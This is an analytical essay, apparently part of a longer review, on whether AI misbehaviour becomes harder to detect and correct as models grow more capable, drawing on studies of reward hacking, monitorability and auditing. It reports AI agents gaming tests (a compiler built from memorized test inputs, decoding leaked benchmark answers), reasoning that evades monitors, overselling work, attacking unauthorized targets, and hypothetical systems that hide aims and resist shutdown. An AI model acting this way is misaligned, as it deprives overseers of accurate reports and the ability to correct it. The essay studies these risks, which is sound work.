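Dung asks what ChatGPT and the boat-racing agent imply about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term to mean a system that surpasses people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and has some competence in many others.

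He suggests that misalignment might be less of a risk in such a system. Misaligned systems are less useful, so developers have less reason to deploy them, and the danger of a misaligned AGI is a further reason not to. He concedes that companies and armies would still have strong reasons to use an AGI. Greater capability might also make training more effective. Some of ChatGPT's false and offensive answers came from generalizing poorly from human feedback, since raters would have marked them down if they had come up in training. A more capable model might apply the same feedback more reliably to new situations.

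But more sophisticated outputs are harder to judge. If an AGI reasons about science better than its readers, they may be unable to tell its discoveries from its hallucinations. A more capable system should also be better at finding gaps between its reward and what its designers want, and Dung expects a superintelligent system to find every one. Such gaps are hard to avoid in important work. For example, an army wants to win a war, but also to spare civilians and respect human rights, and no simple score captures the right balance.

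Human feedback rewards answers that raters believe are true, even when they are false. This mattered little for ChatGPT, which often failed to produce answers that raters would accept at all. A more capable system could learn which false beliefs people hold and repeat them. With enough control over what people read, it could also spread false beliefs and then get good ratings for agreeing with them.

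A model that gets better at earning good ratings should lose the faults that raters catch, but it may keep or develop faults they miss. If so, greater capability helps remove faults only to the extent that people can spot individual instances of them.

Dung's last two concerns apply only to very powerful systems and rest on a different argument. According to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Shutdown or retraining could stop an AGI from pursuing its current goal, so it would have reason to resist them. If it also understood that it was a model in training, it would have reason to behave well until its developers could no longer stop it. If they punished the misconduct they caught, it might learn to hide the rest.

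| Step in the argument | Expected effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems are less useful | Developers release fewer of them | Extrapolates from ChatGPT |
| Capable models generalize better from feedback | Removal gets easier | Extrapolates from ChatGPT |
| Outputs become harder to judge | Noticing gets harder | Extrapolates from ChatGPT and game-playing agents |
| Exploits become subtler | Both get harder | Extrapolates from the boat agent and from human feedback |
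| The system hides its aims | Noticing gets much harder | Instrumental goals, plus awareness of being in training |
| The system resists correction | Removal may become impossible | Instrumental goals |

Dung doesn't evaluate the thesis about instrumental goals in this paper, and neither of his observed cases supports it. Someone who rejects the thesis can still accept that outputs will become harder to judge and exploits will become subtler. A reviewer suggested that an AGI might recognize a bad goal by itself and revise it. Dung broadly accepts a published reply to this suggestion but leaves the question open.

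Researchers have since observed that some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. This takes some awareness of their situation, which is part of what the argument assumes, but it is far from hiding a long-term aim. If a system did resist correction, developers could no longer rely on their usual trial and error, because they might not be able to undo the first failure.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

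Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this is no longer true for coding agents, which can produce complex programs faster than anyone can reliably check them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that verifying what an agent did is often the bottleneck in training research and coding agents.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured in *SpecBench* how misleading the usual check, whether code passes the visible tests, can be. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. One set of tests, which the agents could see, checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might group records, while a hidden test might combine two tables, group the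 results and filter them.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. A developer who saw only the visible test results could not have told these programs from working ones.

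The problem grew with program size. The gap was at most 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which is too strong. A program that fails the hidden tests doesn't meet the specification, since those tests add no new requirements, but an agent that tried to connect the features and failed would produce the same gap as one that never tried. The result is therefore better evidence that bad work is hard to notice than that agents cheat.

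AI reviewers do well on simpler cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on LiveCodeBench problems and found that an AI judge was highly effective at recognizing unambiguous cheating, and that hidden tests added little. But both monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried missed much of the cheating on the larger impossible tasks. The stronger monitor missed less, so progress in AI helps reviewers too.

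A reviewer may also need to judge whether the tests are good. The Qwen team built an AI judge for this purpose and compared it with human annotations. On a combined measure of precision and completeness, it scored 91 to 95 out of 100 at judging whether a task's instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 at judging whether the tests matched the instructions. Judging that match requires working out what the tests cover, and the mismatches are often subtle.

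Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that in his own projects, AI reviewers and instructions tailored to a specific fault resolved about 80 percent of one problem and about 50 percent of another. But reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if the agents working on it had already used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects that the agents had effectively optimized their work for the first reviewers, and that this also misled later ones. It seems to him that the apparent quality of AI outputs is improving faster than their actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check.

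### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitorability is the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains the evidence a monitor needs to catch misconduct. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models.

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI based its warning that the model could evade monitors largely on tests in which researchers told it to try. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests. The researchers found no sign that the model concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

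Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on controlling its own written reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Forkast calls this an improvement, and it may be one for users who want the reasoning in a certain form. But it is bad for monitoring, because a model that can control what it writes can also leave out evidence of its misbehavior.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

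These reports make detection look harder, but they cover only one model and its successor. The trend could reverse if developers gave up some performance for reasoning that people can read. A monitor can also use other evidence, such as a log of the commands an agent ran, which doesn't become harder to read when the reasoning does.

### Automated auditing

Automated auditing is the main reason to expect misbehavior to become easier to detect. Pooling the findings of many AI auditors already helped in Anthropic's auditing game, and more capable models should make better auditors. If AI auditors also become cheaper, a developer could search for faults that it could never have paid people to look for.

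But the models under audit are also improving. AuditBench can't show whether they are improving faster than the auditors, because all its target models came from the same version of Llama. To measure this, researchers would have to plant similar faults in successive generations of models and have an auditor from each generation examine the models from that generation. If an auditor from 2026 finds more faults in a 2024 model than earlier auditors did, auditors have improved, but a developer won't necessarily find more faults in its newest model.

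### Whether reward hacking grows with capability

The best available evidence on removal concerns reward hacking, since developers have worked on it for years and several groups have compared models. Rogero compares the groups' findings, which conflict.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the software company Cursor, describes tests built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. An agent with access to a project's history or the internet can sometimes look up the fix. When Cursor removed this access, scores dropped sharply, which suggests that the model had looked up many solutions it couldn't work out itself.

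| Source | Kind of task | Finding on more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Impossible tasks | They generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one |
| Jain, 2026 | Real bugs with published fixes | They generally cheated more, except for GPT models |
| METR, 2026, as cited by Rogero | Software tasks of varying length | GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on the same setup |
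| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Large programs written from scratch | They had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose that a model cheats only when it can't find an honest solution. Its cheating rate is then

share of tasks it can't solve honestly × share of those on which it cheats

Suppose an older model can solve 40 percent of a set of tasks and cheats on half of the rest. A newer model can solve 80 percent of the same set, but it cheats on three-quarters of the rest because it is better at finding exploits.

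| Tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed set for both | 60% × 50% = 30% | 20% × 75% = 15% |
| A harder set for the newer model, which again can't solve 60% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 60% × 75% = 45% |
| Impossible tasks | 100% × 50% = 50% | 100% × 75% = 75% |

On the fixed set, the newer model seems to cheat half as often, although it is more inclined to cheat when stuck. Users are likely to see something closer to the second row, since they give better models harder work. Rogero cites two findings that fit this explanation. In Kunvar Thaman's 2026 benchmark, models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, and METR found something similar.

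The explanation is incomplete, however. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a program before it can cheat the tests. More capable models can also find new exploits in an old set of tasks. Rogero describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked online for the encoded answers and tried to decode them. It succeeded in two of 18 attempts. A weaker model would probably not have got as far as trying to decode the answers.

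None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, because developers also changed their training. The lower rates in newer Claude models may reflect better repairs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol's high rate may reflect more reinforcement learning. In a study that Rogero cites, Højmark and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to hold beliefs about what its users and its graders wanted. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favored the graders, and this preference grew as training progressed.

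### Repairs that have to keep up with the model

The Qwen team's experiment suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they keep looking for new forms of it. The team had already removed later changes from the history of each practice program and blocked internet access where the task didn't need it. Even so, 4.3 percent of attempts retrieved a published solution, and 72 percent of these attempts passed the tests, compared with 60 percent of all attempts.

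The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and edited files, and penalized suspicious steps. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new ways to cheat, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed by cheating fell from 28.6 percent without the monitor to 0.6 percent with it. The share passed without detected cheating rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent.

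The 0.6 percent figure is probably too low, because the researchers used the same monitor for training and for counting the remaining cheating. Training against a monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The regular updates should limit this but can't rule it out, since the reviewer may miss the same tricks.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. If this is right, a developer that stops updating its checks should expect today's success rate for repairs to fall as its models improve, even if it uses the same training method. Removing misbehavior would then depend on how quickly the developer notices each new way a model gets around the checks.

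OpenAI's tests of Astra show a different kind of improvement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while Astra never did. An attack on the wrong target leaves traces outside the model's written reasoning, so lower monitorability doesn't necessarily undermine this result. But the result comes from a single test by the developer, and the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, again tended to exceed its authorized tasks.

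### Greenblatt's possible futures

Greenblatt describes several futures, each with a different part of the problem left unsolved. He calls them caricatures and expects reality to be a mixture of them.

In "Hackistan", a world of control failures, models cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways. Developers can often detect the cheating afterwards but can't get rid of it.

In "Slopolis", even very capable models do poor work that looks good, in areas where checking is hard or experts disagree. The models may not know the work is poor. Developers could notice the general problem, though Greenblatt thinks AI companies are biased against doing so. Even if they did, they would struggle to tell which outputs were bad, which would make the fault hard to train out. This is also a control failure, but better detection of individual bad outputs might fix it.

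In "Lurkville", models are scheming against their developers but waiting to act, and nobody has caught them. This would be the most serious detection failure. While the scheming stays hidden, Lurkville looks just like "Easyland", where training has worked and the models aren't scheming. Greenblatt thinks developers could tell the two apart if they were confident that their models weren't capable enough to scheme without getting caught. That confidence would be harder to justify as models become more capable.

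At the start of 2025 he thought Hackistan was the likely direction. By April 2026 he considered Slopolis more likely around the time AI can fully automate AI research. One reason was that models still reasoned mostly in readable text, which makes scheming and well-hidden cheating less likely. He expected this to change before full automation, and said he would then worry much more about scheming. Astra's looped design is a small step away from reasoning in readable text, although the model still writes out much of its reasoning.

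He also describes how an attempt to fix visible cheating could lead to hidden cheating, which is worse. Companies may start training models on real work for customers, because this would directly improve the behavior that customers complain about. But if the reward depends on what happens over weeks or months, it may also favor models that prevent anyone from ever discovering a cheat. Inoculation prompting would be less effective here, because a developer often can't repeat real work with a different prompt.

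### His forecasts and the evidence since

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI. The 45 percent chance of near-complete elimination used in the Bayesian example comes from the same forecast. Both figures account for users setting harder tasks as models improve. He was fairly confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason, but much less sure that they would stop overselling their work.

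He made an exception for tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work on which experts often disagree, where he thought similar misalignment would very likely persist. With less confidence, he also expected it to persist on tasks that an expert with AI help can't review quickly, and expected a subtler form on somewhat easier tasks.

The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Reports by Cursor and METR in June 2026 show that cheating was still common two months after the forecasts were made, but Astra's result on OpenAI's scope test is some evidence of rapid improvement.

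OpenAI's later models fit Greenblatt's distinction between quitting early and overselling. GPT‑6.1 Astra was less prone to stop early than earlier models but more deceptive about its work, and GPT‑6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT‑6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. These results bear only indirectly on Greenblatt's forecasts, which he based mostly on Anthropic's models and on unusually large tasks. They make it somewhat less likely that overselling will be almost eliminated by April 2027, but they provide little evidence about whether it will be greatly reduced.

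### Two developers with the same record

The earlier persistence formula included two developers whose models each kept half of their faults. The first noticed only half but fixed everything it noticed. The second noticed everything but fixed only half. If both always try to fix what they notice, changes in noticing and removal affect them as follows:

| Change | First developer: faults that persist | Second developer: faults that persist |
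|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (all unnoticed) | 50% (all known) |
| Noticing becomes perfect | 0% | 50% (all known) |
| Removal becomes perfect | 50% (all unnoticed) | 0% |
| The removal rate halves | 75% (50% unnoticed, 25% known) | 75% (all known) |
| The noticing rate halves | 75% (all unnoticed) | 75% (50% unnoticed, 25% known) |

An improvement in detection or control helps only the developer that lacks it, while a decline hurts both developers equally. So if more capable models are harder to correct, the developer with a good record on repairs will lose that record, and its experience with current models will give it little reason to expect this.

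If a percentage point of improvement costs the same for either rate, spending on the lower rate reduces persistence more. Raising either rate by one point reduces persistence by one point multiplied by the other rate. For a developer that notices 90 percent of faults and removes 30 percent of those, one more point of removal reduces persistence by 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 for one more point of noticing. The comparison changes if one point costs much more than the other, or if better noticing also makes repairs more effective, as the Qwen experiment suggests it can.

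A developer can estimate from its own repairs how often it removes the faults it finds, but it can't count the faults it has missed. It can therefore easily mistake a decline in detection for progress. If an old model and a new one each have 100 faults, and the developer finds 50 in the old model but only 25 in the new one, it may conclude that the new model is better behaved. A decline in removal is more obvious because the list of known, unrepaired faults gets longer.

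A failure to control misbehavior gives a developer much more warning than a failure to detect it. A developer that knows about a fault it can't remove can warn users, limit what the model may do or delay the next model. If repairs take longer with each generation, it can see this before the faults become dangerous. A developer that hasn't detected a fault can do none of this, and may first learn of the fault from an accident. Monitoring and outside audits are useful even to a developer that is bad at fixing faults, because they give it more time to respond.

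### Which failure is worse

An unnoticed fault seems worse because nobody tries to correct it and developers can't consider it when deciding whether to release a model. According to Dung, the danger is greatest with a system that hides its aims. Its developers would see a very useful product with no apparent fault, so they would underestimate the risk and have strong reasons to deploy it. By the time they discovered the fault, they might be unable to shut the system down.

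The case for the opposite view is that knowledge of a fault protects nobody if the developer releases the model anyway. Let k be the share of known but unremovable faults that a developer releases. If it tries to fix everything it notices, the share of all faults that reach users is

(1 − d) + d(1 − r)k

The first developer releases 50 percent of its faults whatever k is, because it doesn't know about those faults. The second releases 50 percent if k is 1, but only 10 percent if k is 0.2. OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra but released GPT‑6.2 Astra with a known fault.

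By this count a known fault is never worse than an unnoticed one, but the count omits how long each lasts. An unnoticed fault that is easy to fix may end within days of discovery, as much of GPT‑4o's flattery did, while a known fault that nobody can remove may remain through many generations of models.

The value of k may also rise as models improve, because developers give up more when they hold back a more useful model. Greenblatt expects developers to hand much of their safety research to AI soon and in a great hurry. Even if everyone knows that the available models do sloppy work on hard-to-check questions, developers may use them because they have no better option. The poor research could leave the next generation of models less safe, and he expects the sloppiness to last longest in hard-to-check research.

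Failing to detect a fault is probably the greater danger when the fault is so severe that the developer would cancel a release over it. Failing to remove faults probably matters more when they are milder and the model is very useful, since developers have already released such models. Better detection helps most at companies willing to act on what they learn, and does little good at a company that would release the model anyway, until someone finds a fix or a regulator intervenes.
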